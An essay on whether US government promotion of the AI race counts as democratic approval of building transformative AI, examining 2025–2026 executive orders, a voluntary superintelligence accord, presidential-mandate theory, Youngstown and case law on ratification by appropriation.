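# Government promotion of the AI race as implied democratic endorsement

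## What governments have done to promote AI, and what has not been put to a vote

Governments promote artificial intelligence (AI) by publishing national strategies, funding research and computing, buying AI systems for their armed forces and removing legal obstacles for the companies that build them. Officials often describe the effort as a race, chiefly between the United States and China, for the lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several of the leading companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would greatly exceed them. Either could be transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. No national legislature appears to have voted on whether anyone should build transformative AI, which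 is a different question from whether a country should lead in AI.

The backing of elected governments nonetheless invites an inference. Voters choose the government, the government promotes AI, and so the public has approved of AI's development, including whatever the companies are working toward. Pulled apart, this rests on four claims:

1. The government acted: it did something official to promote AI.
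2. The act expresses approval, and is not just a purchase, say, or a reaction to a rival.
3. The approval covers building transformative AI, and not only better software or a larger chip industry.
4. The approval is the public's, and not merely that of the officials who gave it.

Nobody disputes that the United States government has acted to promote AI. Concluding that the public has endorsed the AI race requires further steps, and each can be doubted. Someone can agree that the White House warmly approves of AI and still doubt that its approval extends to AGI, or grant that a president approves even of AGI and doubt that the voters do. People can also approve of a thing without giving anyone permission to do it.

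### Approval and permission

Suppose the owner of a ground-floor flat starts digging a basement beneath a shared building. The dig is legal if no regulation forbids it. The residents' elected committee then praises the project in its newsletter because a basement will raise the building's value. This official expression of approval is an endorsement, but it gives the owner no new right. If the committee had written nothing but let her run her drill off the communal electricity, a neighbour might have inferred that it approved, and this would be an implied endorsement.

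The other residents hear their neighbor's drill for months and do not complain. They have acquiesced, meaning that they knew about the drilling and did not object. People sometimes treat this as approval, though the residents may have assumed that someone else was dealing with it. To authorize the work, the residents or a committee with the power to decide for them would have to agree that she may dig to a certain depth under the foundations they all depend on. Democratic authorization is likewise a decision, by a country's public or its representatives, to give someone the right to do a specified thing on the public's behalf or at its risk.

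Legitimacy has two senses. In the normative sense it is the right to decide for others, and in the sociological sense it is the public's belief in that right. The digger's neighbours may all trust her when she has no right to dig, or distrust her even though the residents properly voted to let her. The basement is an easier case in one respect, because everybody knows what a basement is. AGI has no universally agreed definition, as Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race*. A legislature that wanted to authorize AGI would first have to define it.

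### Strategies, orders, statutes, money and contracts

Official acts differ in who makes them, whom they bind and whether a legislature has to agree. The weakest is a strategy, which sets out aims and assigns tasks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists many "recommended policy actions", most of them assigned to a named agency, but the law doesn't change until an agency uses a power it already has. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, is labelled "enacted". This could mislead a casual reader, because the executive adopted the plan and no legislature passed it. According to the entry, the plan applies mainly to the government, not the private sector.

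An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can draw only on powers that the president already holds under the Constitution or an earlier statute. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reflects this limit in its customary opening, "By the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws". An order can impose requirements on private companies where Congress has given the president the power to do so. For example, President Biden's AI order of 2023, number 14110, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their largest training runs.

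When Trump returned to office, he easily rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which makes it harder to treat a president's AI policy as evidence of public approval. If Trump's promotion of AI shows that the public approves because an elected president signed it, then Biden's order showed that the public wanted caution, and the public changed its mind on inauguration day. A defender of the inference could reply that voters did change course in the intervening election, but would need evidence that AI influenced their votes.

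A statute has to pass both houses of Congress and get the president's signature. In practice, a contested bill also needs 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A statute can impose duties on everyone. By contrast, order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and has no penalty clause, and only Congress can change the statutory definition of AI. For now the new term means what the old one meant, so an agency document from after that date that praises "super intelligence" may be referring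 to ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

An appropriation is a law that lets the executive spend public money for stated purposes. Legislators vote on appropriations, which makes them the most promising place to look for democratic approval, but the vote covers only the purposes as written. The same caution applies to bills that propose funding. House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the bill would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for a federal center that would write and test rules for safe AI. Legislators who voted for that funding would be approving standards and testing.

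A government contract binds only the agency and the company that sign it. Congress supplies the money in bulk and seldom votes on individual contracts. Contracts give officials some leverage over developers, although a developer can decline a contract if it dislikes the conditions. For example, the Action Plan recommends that the government contract only with developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) who ensure that their products are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

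### The American record since January 2025

Six acts make up the core of the federal executive's promotion of AI under Trump.

| Date | Act and what it does | Who acted | Legal force | Binds private developers? | Did a legislature vote on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Order 14179 on AI leadership: makes American AI dominance federal policy and calls for an action plan | The president | Executive order to agencies | No | No |
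| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan: lists over 90 federal actions to speed up AI development and use | The White House | Strategy; works only through powers that agencies already have | No | No |
| 24 November 2025 | Genesis Mission order: has the Department of Energy build a computing platform for AI-driven science | The president | Executive order to agencies | No; companies take part by agreement | No |
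| 11 December 2025 | Order 14365 against state AI laws: sets up a task force to challenge them in court and cuts some states off from certain broadband funds | The president | Executive order to agencies; does not itself repeal any state law | No | No |
| 2 June 2026 | Order 14409 on innovation and security: strengthens federal cyber defenses and leads to a framework for government review of frontier models | The president | Executive order to agencies; the framework is voluntary | No | No |
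| 29 September 2026 | White House accord on "super intelligence": commits signatories to four layers of controls and audits | The president and leaders of six technology companies | Voluntary; not legally enforceable | Not by its own force | No |

All but the last of these acts are instructions to officials about what to prioritize, remove or defend. The last records promises, and none of them licenses a company to build anything.

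The US government's approval of AI development is easiest to show for 2025, when it was stated outright and doesn't have to be inferred from silence or spending. The January order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (copy from the Benton Institute), made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance". In the Action Plan, the White House wrote that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and that private companies would build them while the government created favorable conditions. On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order declaring that the country must lead in developing "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities".

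The acts of 2026 are more mixed. In the June order, Trump still boasted of refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack, and as directing agencies to protect federal infrastructure from it. The September accord followed suggestions from technology executives that the industry slow down or risk losing control, as Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* recounts. The later texts show growing alarm, so the six acts can't be read as the same endorsement repeated.

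The public cannot have approved the terms of the June order's framework for reviewing frontier models, because the government has kept the framework confidential. In September 2026 more than two dozen organizations, including the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish it. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they concede that some portions may need to stay secret but call disclosure of the standards and structure an "unequivocal duty".

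Trump described the accord as "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Constitutions usually take their authority from some form of ratification, but the accord has only seven signatures. It may still have indirect legal consequences, as Arnold & Porter warn that a company that breaks its public promises could face claims of unfair or deceptive practice. The signatories also acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which implies that the steps were not yet law.

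The administration has run into the same limit with state laws. Its fact sheet on the December order is titled *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, but three months later it asked Congress to create such a framework. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) reproduces the request, which lists what "Congress should" do, including overriding state AI laws that impose undue burdens and creating no new federal rulemaking body for AI. By late November 2026, the attempts to displace state AI law had come from an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The request to Congress suggests that the administration did not consider its own policy a sufficient decision for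 the country.

### The decision that nobody has taken

Neither chamber of Congress appears to have held a floor vote on the specific questions of whether anyone may build transformative AI, who may do so, under what conditions, or who would bear the risk, so Congress has neither given permission nor refused it.

The evidence for other countries is thinner. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in 2024, but it was voting on rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, not on whether to pursue transformative ones. China's cabinet issued the country's national AI plan in 2017, and British ministers issued the AI Opportunities Action Plan in 2025. No parliament is widely reported to have considered whether to pursue transformative AI. A vote in a small country could have gone unnoticed, so the claim about national legislatures in general is less certain than the claim about Congress.

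Congress has voted on related matters. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 9 November 2026 senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also deals with the electricity costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The first vote concerned who may regulate AI, and the second concerned how to build and power infrastructure. A senator could have voted either way on both, whether they wanted superintelligence as soon as possible or never.

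Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had found no timetable for a vote on a superintelligence ban or on two other AI safety bills in the Senate. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would set rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for the developers of the largest models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that the bill's Democratic co-author was still rewriting it. The next day, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Democrats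 won both chambers in the November midterms and take over in January, but Trump will still hold the veto.

Passing the FRONTIER Act would come closer to a legislative decision than anything on the record now, because a law that requires audits of frontier developers presupposes that they may go on developing. Congress still would not have voted on the goal of superintelligence itself. If the Sanders and Casar ban came to a vote, members would vote directly on that goal. If the ban failed, they would have declined to forbid superintelligence, but the companies' legal position would not change, and the public would not have given the companies a new right to go ahead.

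## The view that an elected government's policy is enough

If a president's policy already counts as the country's decision, the missing vote in Congress matters less. Americans choose a president partly to set national priorities, and presidents have long set them on trade, energy and diplomacy without asking Congress to approve each one. On this view, AI is no different. Trump won the 2024 election and made American dominance in AI federal policy within days of taking office, and anyone who dislikes the policy can vote for another party next time.

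### Speed, secrecy and blame

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a strong executive in *The Federalist 70* (1788), one of a series of essays urging Americans to ratify the Constitution. He wrote that one person will generally act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group. If foreign spies were copying a frontier AI model from a company's servers, for example, the government would have to respond within hours and could hardly debate its response in public first.

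Hamilton also thought a single executive was safer. When a council governs badly, its members can blame one another, and voters can't tell whom to punish. With one president, voters know whose policy it is and can criticize or remove him.

But Hamilton's case for speed applies to the executive. In a legislature, he wrote, quick decisions are "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement encourages deliberation and restrains the majority. So his argument strongly supports letting a president respond to an AI-enabled cyberattack. It gives less support to letting a president decide whether the country should pursue transformative AI, because people could debate that for months without harm, unless a rival were so close behind that months mattered. Secrecy is also a problem on Hamilton's own terms, since voters can't punish misconduct they can't discover, and the government's framework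 for reviewing frontier models is confidential.

Elena Kagan, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later joined the Supreme Court, gave a modern version of the argument in *Presidential Administration* (2001). Congress leaves federal agencies a lot of discretion, and Kagan argued that the president should usually direct how they use it. She reasoned that the public can see what a president does more easily than what a bureaucracy does, and that presidents have to care about national opinion, while agency staff, interest groups and congressional committees have narrower constituencies. She put little weight on the previous election, conceding that results alone rarely show support for even a winner's most important positions. She put more weight on a president's desire to be re-elected or, in a second term, to secure a legacy and a friendly successor.

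This is a better argument than an appeal to the last election, because it doesn't require anybody to have voted on AI. If Kagan is right, a president with an unpopular AI policy will tend to adjust it. A defender could point to Trump's shift from his 2025 orders to the controls and audits in the September 2026 accord, although the accord also followed warnings from the industry.

However, Kagan was comparing the president with the other people who might direct the agencies. She did not claim that a president's policy can replace legislation, and she accepted that Congress has broad power to shield agencies from presidential control. Her argument gives Trump a good claim to decide how the Department of Energy uses the powers that Congress gave it. But no statute appears to ask any agency to decide whether companies may build superintelligence, so a president has no delegated discretion to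 direct on that question. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) objects that even where Congress has delegated a decision, presidential control can sideline the agency's experts and the law that Congress passed. Kagan herself warned that presidents are freer to favor narrow interests when the public cannot see how they direct agencies.

### What Republicans promised in 2024

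A more direct version of the view is that voters approved Trump's AI policy by electing him after he told them what it would be.

He told them little about AI. The platform that the Republican Party (2024) adopted in July opens with 20 promises, from sealing the border to keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency, and none of them mentions AI. AI gets two sentences in the third of ten chapters, between cryptocurrency and space. In the first, the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order" on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. In the second, it said it supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The chapter also contains a general promise to lead the world in "Emerging Industries".

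Trump had already promised the repeal at a rally in late 2023, where he also pledged to ban using AI to censor Americans' speech, according to Defense One (2024). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out in *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) that he did not explain in his acceptance speech what "human flourishing" meant.

The 2024 Republican platform specifically promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. If the election gave him a mandate for any AI policy, it was for that repeal. The rest of his AI record goes well beyond the platform, which doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence, a federal computing platform for AI-driven science or overriding state AI laws.

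The main candidates didn't disagree about whether America should lead, either. Kamala Harris told the Democratic convention that she would make sure America led the world on AI and that it, not China, won "the competition for the 21st century", as GZERO Media reported. Nearly everyone who voted chose a candidate who promised AI leadership, which a defender could treat as a consensus. But voters who wanted the country to slow down had no major-party candidate to choose, so their votes can't show that they agreed. Voters could express a view about Biden's order by choosing Trump over Harris, but that choice revealed very little about their views on racing.

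People who welcomed the repeal could want different things from it. Many Republican voters still wanted the next administration to deal with privacy, misinformation and the effects on workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to how Biden had acted, saying in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". A voter who backed the repeal for Thierer's reason would have been voting against presidents making AI policy alone, so that vote is hard to count as support for Trump's later orders.

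### Why a vote is not a verdict on each policy

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that presidents' claims to a mandate were usually empty. In *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, Dahl (1988) traced such claims back to Andrew Jackson and criticized the reasoning behind them. He published a shorter version in 1990 as "Myth of the Presidential Mandate". An election gives the winner legal authority and shows whom the largest group of voters preferred. Believers in mandates add that a clear majority preferred the winner because of his policies, and that his policies should therefore prevail when he and Congress disagree. But voters may have preferred him for other reasons, in which case the conclusion about Congress doesn't follow.

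Dahl drew on surveys that Stanley Kelley analyzed in *Interpreting Elections* (1983). Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon won by landslides in 1964 and 1972. Among people who cared about some of the winners' main policies, large majorities supported those policies, yet no more than 21 percent of respondents cited any one of them as a reason to like the winner or his party. In 1980, many of Ronald Reagan's voters were more interested in getting rid of Jimmy Carter. Trump won slightly less than half of the popular vote in 2024, so he lacked a clear majority regardless of his voters' reasons.

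Andrew Jackson had a better claim to a policy mandate than most presidents. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States, the bank became the main issue in that year's election, and he won. Even his opponents privately saw the result as something like a popular ratification of his policy. A mandate on AI would require roughly the same sequence, in which a president takes a position on a named question, it becomes the main issue in the campaign, and he wins. In 2024 the named question was at most Biden's executive order, and the campaign was not mainly about it.

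Mandate theory also includes a rule that weakens the case of those who usually invoke it. In Kelley's account, which Dahl quotes, governments should not make major policy innovations unless voters have had a chance to consider them in an election, except in emergencies. Helping companies develop transformative AI is clearly a major innovation, so anyone who uses the theory to defend this policy would have to show that voters considered it in 2024 or that the race with China is an emergency.

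Voters' inattention is one reason an election result may not show support for a particular policy, but the problem can arise even when every voter knows exactly what each party stands for. For example, party Y might want to speed up AI while party X wants to slow it down. The parties might also disagree about taxes and immigration, with each voter choosing the party they agree with on more issues.

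| Voter | Sides with on taxes | Sides with on immigration | Sides with on AI | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 3 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 4 | X | X | X | X |
| 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Result | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 |

Party Y wins the election, although most voters prefer party X's position on every issue. Y's leader would probably claim a mandate to speed up AI, even though three of the five voters, including one who voted for Y, wanted to slow it down. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this result in 1976 and named it the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had warned about the harm of mixing separate issues in a single contest.

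The full paradox is rare. In *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, Kelly (1989) generated 100,000 random sets of preferences for each size of electorate. With three issues, the paradox appeared in about 1.5 percent of the sets with five voters and 3.6 percent with 21, and it became rarer as he added issues. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* makes different assumptions about voters and gives a figure below 2 percent for three issues and large electorates.

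A mandate on AI can fail much more easily than this, because the winner only needs to be on the less popular side of that one issue. Suppose two parties take opposite sides on three issues and a very large number of voters have random opinions. The correlation between a voter's opinion on AI and their vote is then one half, so the winner will hold the minority position on AI about one time in three. In reality, many people adopt their party's views, which makes a mismatch less likely, but elections also involve more than three issues, which makes it more likely.

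### Representatives who use their own judgment

A defender can grant all this and reply that nobody needs a mandate. We elect representatives to study questions we have no time for, and we don't expect to vote on each answer. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician, refused to put his constituents' opinions above his own judgment of their interests. Hanna Pitkin, a political theorist, argued that representatives who had to follow instructions couldn't make the compromises that legislation usually requires. Dahl mentions both arguments but doesn't answer them in his critique of mandates. He agrees with part of the reply, since he thinks an election gives a president legitimate authority to try to get policies adopted "by constitutional means". But he thinks it gives members of Congress the same authority, so a president has no better claim than they do to represent the public's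 judgment.

Burke's argument applies to Congress at least as well as to the president. Burke was a member of Parliament defending his freedom to listen to a debate and change his mind, and a president who signs an order has not gone through such a debate. The argument also assumes that the representative has considered the question, but a president who decides that America should beat China in AI has not necessarily decided whether anyone should build superintelligence.

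In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Pitkin distinguished two common accounts of what makes someone a representative. One is that people authorize the representative in advance to act for them, and the other is that the representative has to answer to them afterwards. She thought neither was enough, because an official could properly win office and face the voters while ignoring their interests in between. She wanted representatives to act in their constituents' interests, to be responsive to them, and to have good reasons to offer when they go against their wishes.

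For most of Trump's AI policy, holding him accountable afterwards works reasonably well. A later president can rescind his orders as easily as he rescinded Biden's, and voters who disliked his policies could already vote for the other party in the 2026 midterms. Accountability afterwards may not work for transformative AI. If a company releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, the next president can't recall the copies, and if developers lose control of a superintelligent system, there may be no later election that could help. Trump also can't run for president again, so he has less electoral reason to be careful than a first-term president. Kagan would answer that Trump still cares about his legacy and his successor.

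Elected officials may sometimes take irreversible decisions without a specific vote. Governments have gone to war and built nuclear weapons on the judgment of a few people, and holding back can be irreversible too, if a hostile country gets there first and keeps its lead. But when voters can't undo a decision by replacing the person who made it, the official needs clearer authority beforehand for that particular decision, and a general election victory gives little of it. I would want at least a public debate on the question and a vote by people with the power to say no.

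### What a president can do without Congress

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from halting production. The US Supreme Court ruled against him by six to three in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In the most influential opinion, a concurrence, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and he described three situations.

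Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the president to act, expressly or by implication. Biden claimed such authority when he relied on the Defense Production Act in his AI order. A president could claim it for building superintelligence if Congress passed a law telling an agency to do so. Jackson wrote that a president can be said "(for what it may be worth) to personify the federal sovereignty" only when Congress has given this authorization. On his account, winning an election isn't enough to let a president act for the whole federal government.

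When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president has to rely on his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which Congress's inertia or indifference may in practice leave room for the president to act. Most presidential promotion of AI needs little legal power. A president can praise the industry, set goals for agencies or invite executives to sign a voluntary accord. If he ordered companies to train or stop training a model, and no statute authorized the order, a court would have to decide whether the Constitution alone gave him that power.

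Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. He put Truman's steel seizure in this category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could take private property, and Truman had followed none of them. If Congress banned superintelligence and a president funded it anyway, he would be in the same position. Opponents of Trump's order on state AI laws might try a similar argument, because the Senate voted almost unanimously to drop a moratorium on such laws from a bill. But that vote is weaker evidence of Congress's will than a statute would be.

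Jackson's categories concern presidential power, which private companies don't need to train a model. If a court upheld all of Trump's AI orders, it would be ruling that he could lawfully give his agencies those instructions, not that the public had agreed to what the companies are building.

National security doesn't remove these limits. Truman's lawyers argued that he needed the steel for troops he had sent to Korea. Jackson replied that the commander in chief of the armed forces is not also commander in chief of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants". A president who wanted to seize AI companies' data centers to win a race with China would face the same objection unless a statute allowed it.

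Jackson was also wary of emergency powers, which he suspected "would tend to kindle emergencies". In Germany's Weimar Republic, he noted, governments used the president's power to suspend individual rights more than 250 times in 13 years. Britain's Parliament gave ministers sweeping powers in both world wars, but it could dismiss the ministers who used them. He concluded that emergency powers fit with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them. By that standard, a president who thinks that the AI race is an emergency has a reason to ask Congress for authority, and Congress can grant it quickly. Jackson did not think that courts could force Congress to take up the question, and he wrote that only Congress "can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

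## When funding counts as approval in American law

American courts have long accepted that Congress can ratify an executive action, or approve it after the fact, by voting money for it, even without a law that explicitly authorizes it. Since some of the money Congress votes goes to AI, this is probably the best legal argument for treating government backing of AI as more than a president's policy.

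If the residents' committee in the basement example paid an invoice for "excavating the basement," the neighbors could fairly say that it had agreed to the work. They couldn't say so if it had only paid the building's annual electricity bill, which happened to include the power for the drill. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and judges have disagreed about which of them count as approval.

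### Paying for what the executive has done

*Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (Justice Department, Office of Legal Counsel, 2000) collects many of the cases on ratification by funding. In one from 1881, the Supreme Court held that Congress had authorized the Interior Department to appoint agents to protect timber on public land by voting money for their pay.

A better-known example began in June 1933, when President Roosevelt abolished the Shipping Board, which regulated ocean carriers, and gave its work to the Department of Commerce. Two years later the secretary of commerce ordered a shipping company to hand over a record of the rates it had charged that autumn. The company sued, arguing among other things that Congress had never let the president transfer the board's powers. In *Isbrandtsen-Moller Co., Inc. v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court replied that Congress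 appeared to have ratified the transfer. In 1934, 1935 and 1936 Congress had given the department money to carry out the shipping laws, and each of those acts referred to Roosevelt's order.

The company objected that these references were casual. The justices never settled the point, because Congress had also passed the Merchant Marine Act of 1936, which described the board's functions as "now vested in the Department of Commerce" under the order. Lawyers often cite the case for ratification by appropriation, but the company lost because of this ordinary statute. Soon afterwards, in *Swayne & Hoyt v. United States*, the Supreme Court said the funding and the statute together had cured any defect in the transfer.

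Ten years later, the Supreme Court gave funding more weight in *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co* (1947). In December 1946, President Truman had merged the agency that ran wartime price controls with three others to form an Office of Temporary Controls. A wartime statute let him redistribute functions among agencies but did not explicitly let him create a new one. The justices noted that presidents had repeatedly used the statute to create agencies, and they held that Congress had confirmed this reading by funding them. Congress had also voted about $7 million for the new office in an act that cited Truman's order by number. The money was only for the accrued leave of departing staff, and Congress wanted the office closed by the end of June, but the justices still treated the appropriation as Congress's acceptance that Truman had validly put the office's head in charge.

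Congress's knowledge can matter as much as the wording of its laws. In the 1930s the interior secretary charged ranchers a flat fee per animal for temporary licenses to graze public land, while he prepared the slower permit system Congress had asked for. Congress repeatedly gave him part of the proceeds to spend on improving the ranges. In *Brooks v. Dewar*, the Supreme Court found that Congress had ratified the fees by appropriating this money "with full knowledge" of them.

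In the shipping, price-control and grazing cases, a statute already gave the executive something close to the disputed power. The funding resolved a doubt about how far the statute went, but did not create a new power. The Court has been much less willing to treat funding as approval when the executive claimed more power than that.

### Where the Supreme Court refused to infer approval

In 1942 the army removed Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen of Japanese ancestry, from her home in Sacramento. The War Relocation Authority, a civilian agency that Roosevelt had created by executive order, then held her in camps in California and Utah. The government conceded that she was loyal but argued that it needed to detain people like her until it could resettle them in an orderly way, because many communities did not want them.

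The Supreme Court ordered Endo's release. In *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo*, Justice William O. Douglas (1944) wrote that judges should assume lawmakers meant to restrain citizens no more than they had "clearly and unmistakably indicated". Neither the president's orders nor the statute that backed them mentioned detention. Their purpose was to prevent espionage and sabotage, and detaining a loyal citizen did not serve that purpose.

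The government also pointed out that Congress had funded the Authority. Douglas accepted that Congress can ratify through appropriations, but said in a footnote that the appropriation must "plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed", as the Office of Legal Counsel quotes him. Congress had given the Authority a lump sum for its whole program and earmarked nothing for detaining loyal citizens, so it could pay to feed and house the evacuees without approving everything the agency did to them.

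This way of reading a budget protects people from powers that nobody openly voted for, but it also lets judges avoid deciding whether those powers are constitutional. In his separate opinion in *Ex Parte Endo*, Justice Roberts agreed that Endo should go free but complained that his colleagues were ignoring "patent facts", since the executive knew it was detaining loyal citizens. He thought the Court should have faced the constitutional issues instead of pretending that the government hadn't authorized the detention.

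The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). An aeronautical engineer working for a defense contractor had lost his security clearance after hearings in which he could not see much of the evidence or question the witnesses against him. Chief Justice Warren, writing for the Court, rejected the argument that Congress had approved these procedures by continuing to fund aspects of the clearance program. Because the procedures were constitutionally doubtful, the Court required explicit authorization from Congress or the president.

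In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the Tennessee Valley Authority's argument that Congress had overridden the Endangered Species Act by continuing to fund the Tellico Dam. The Authority, a federal power company, had nearly finished the dam when biologists found that it would destroy the known habitat of the snail darter, a fish the Act protected. The dam's funding had been a small part of a lump sum for the whole company, and the support for finishing it appeared in committee reports. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Court thought that the committees responsible for wildlife law would have been surprised to learn that a few lines in those reports had undone their work. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam from the Act by name in a spending law, which shows that an appropriation can change other laws if Congress writes the change into it.

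A defender of implied approval can point out that the courts had particular reasons to be strict in these cases. Endo's liberty was at stake, Greene faced an unfair hearing, and the dam's builders wanted an exception to an existing statute. An ordinary spending program might only have to meet the easier standard in *Fleming*. I think this describes the cases correctly, but under the later major questions doctrine, the size of the power the executive claims can itself be a reason to require clear authorization from Congress.

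### Votes to fund a war in Vietnam

The Vietnam War was a much harder case for courts because Congress had clearly considered it. In August 1964, with only two members voting against, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which backed "all necessary steps, including the use of armed force" to help allies in Southeast Asia, but it never declared war. In May 1965 President Johnson asked for $700 million for the fighting and told members that a vote for the money was also a vote to persist in the war. The House approved the request by 408 to 7. Congress provided more money every year and repeatedly extended the draft.

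In June 1970 two enlisted soldiers, Malcolm Berk and Salvatore Orlando, sued to stop the army from sending them to Vietnam. They argued that Congress had to authorize the war explicitly, though not necessarily by a formal declaration. They also argued that Congress was in a "strait jacket" and could not freely refuse the money and draft extensions, because Johnson had requested them once the war was well under way.

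In *Orlando v. Laird* (1971), the Second Circuit ruled against soldiers who had challenged their orders to Vietnam. The court asked whether Congress had taken "any action" sufficient to authorize or ratify the fighting, and found that it had, citing the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, billions of dollars in funding and the extension of the draft. Later that year the same court held that the funding and the draft extensions were enough even without the resolution, which Congress had by then repealed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the soldiers' appeal in *Orlando*, although Justices Douglas and Brennan wanted to.

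In *Sarnoff v. Connally* (1972), however, another appeals court refused to decide a challenge to military aid spending for the region, reasoning that foreign affairs belonged to Congress and the president.

In the next important case, Representative Parren Mitchell and twelve other House members asked a court to stop the Vietnam War unless Congress explicitly authorized it within 60 days. Congress had repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution by the time the appeals court ruled, so the government relied mainly on votes to fund the war and extend the draft as evidence that Congress had approved it. In *Mitchell v. Laird*, Judge Charles Wyzanski (1973) acknowledged that most of the case law favored the government, including some of his own earlier opinions. He and Chief Judge David Bazelon now thought those decisions were wrong.

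The two judges reasoned that a member of Congress who had opposed the war from the start might still vote for the money because he was "unwilling to abandon without support men already fighting". Wyzanski wrote that judges should not treat votes "cast in pity and piety" as freely given to express consent. On this view, it didn't matter how specifically a spending bill mentioned Vietnam, because describing the war precisely didn't make the vote any freer. The third judge, Edward Tamm, followed the older decisions.

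All three judges still agreed to dismiss the congressmen's suit as a political question, which courts have no power to decide. Wyzanski reasoned that even if Johnson had acted unlawfully, President Nixon, who had inherited the war, could not simply order an immediate end to the fighting when he took office. His duty was to try in good faith to end the war as soon as he safely could. Judging whether he had done so would have required evidence that foreign governments held or that the White House could withhold. The two judges' rejection of consent by appropriation therefore didn't decide the case, so it is weak precedent, however persuasive.

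Judge George MacKinnon had not sat on the case, but he and three colleagues, including Tamm, wanted the full court to rehear it and remove that passage. He accused the two judges of confusing intent with motive. Congress's intent, he argued, appears in the laws it passes, and year after year it had passed laws funding military operations in Vietnam, after hearings about exactly where the money was going. Why individual members voted for those laws is a matter of motive, which courts may not investigate. MacKinnon added that Wyzanski had not shown that a majority voted out of pity, only that someone "might" have.

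MacKinnon has the better legal argument. If a court could set aside a law because members had felt trapped when they passed it, few laws would be safe. But his argument is about what the law permits the executive to do. Members' reasons for voting as they did are still relevant to whether they, as the public's representatives, approved of the war.

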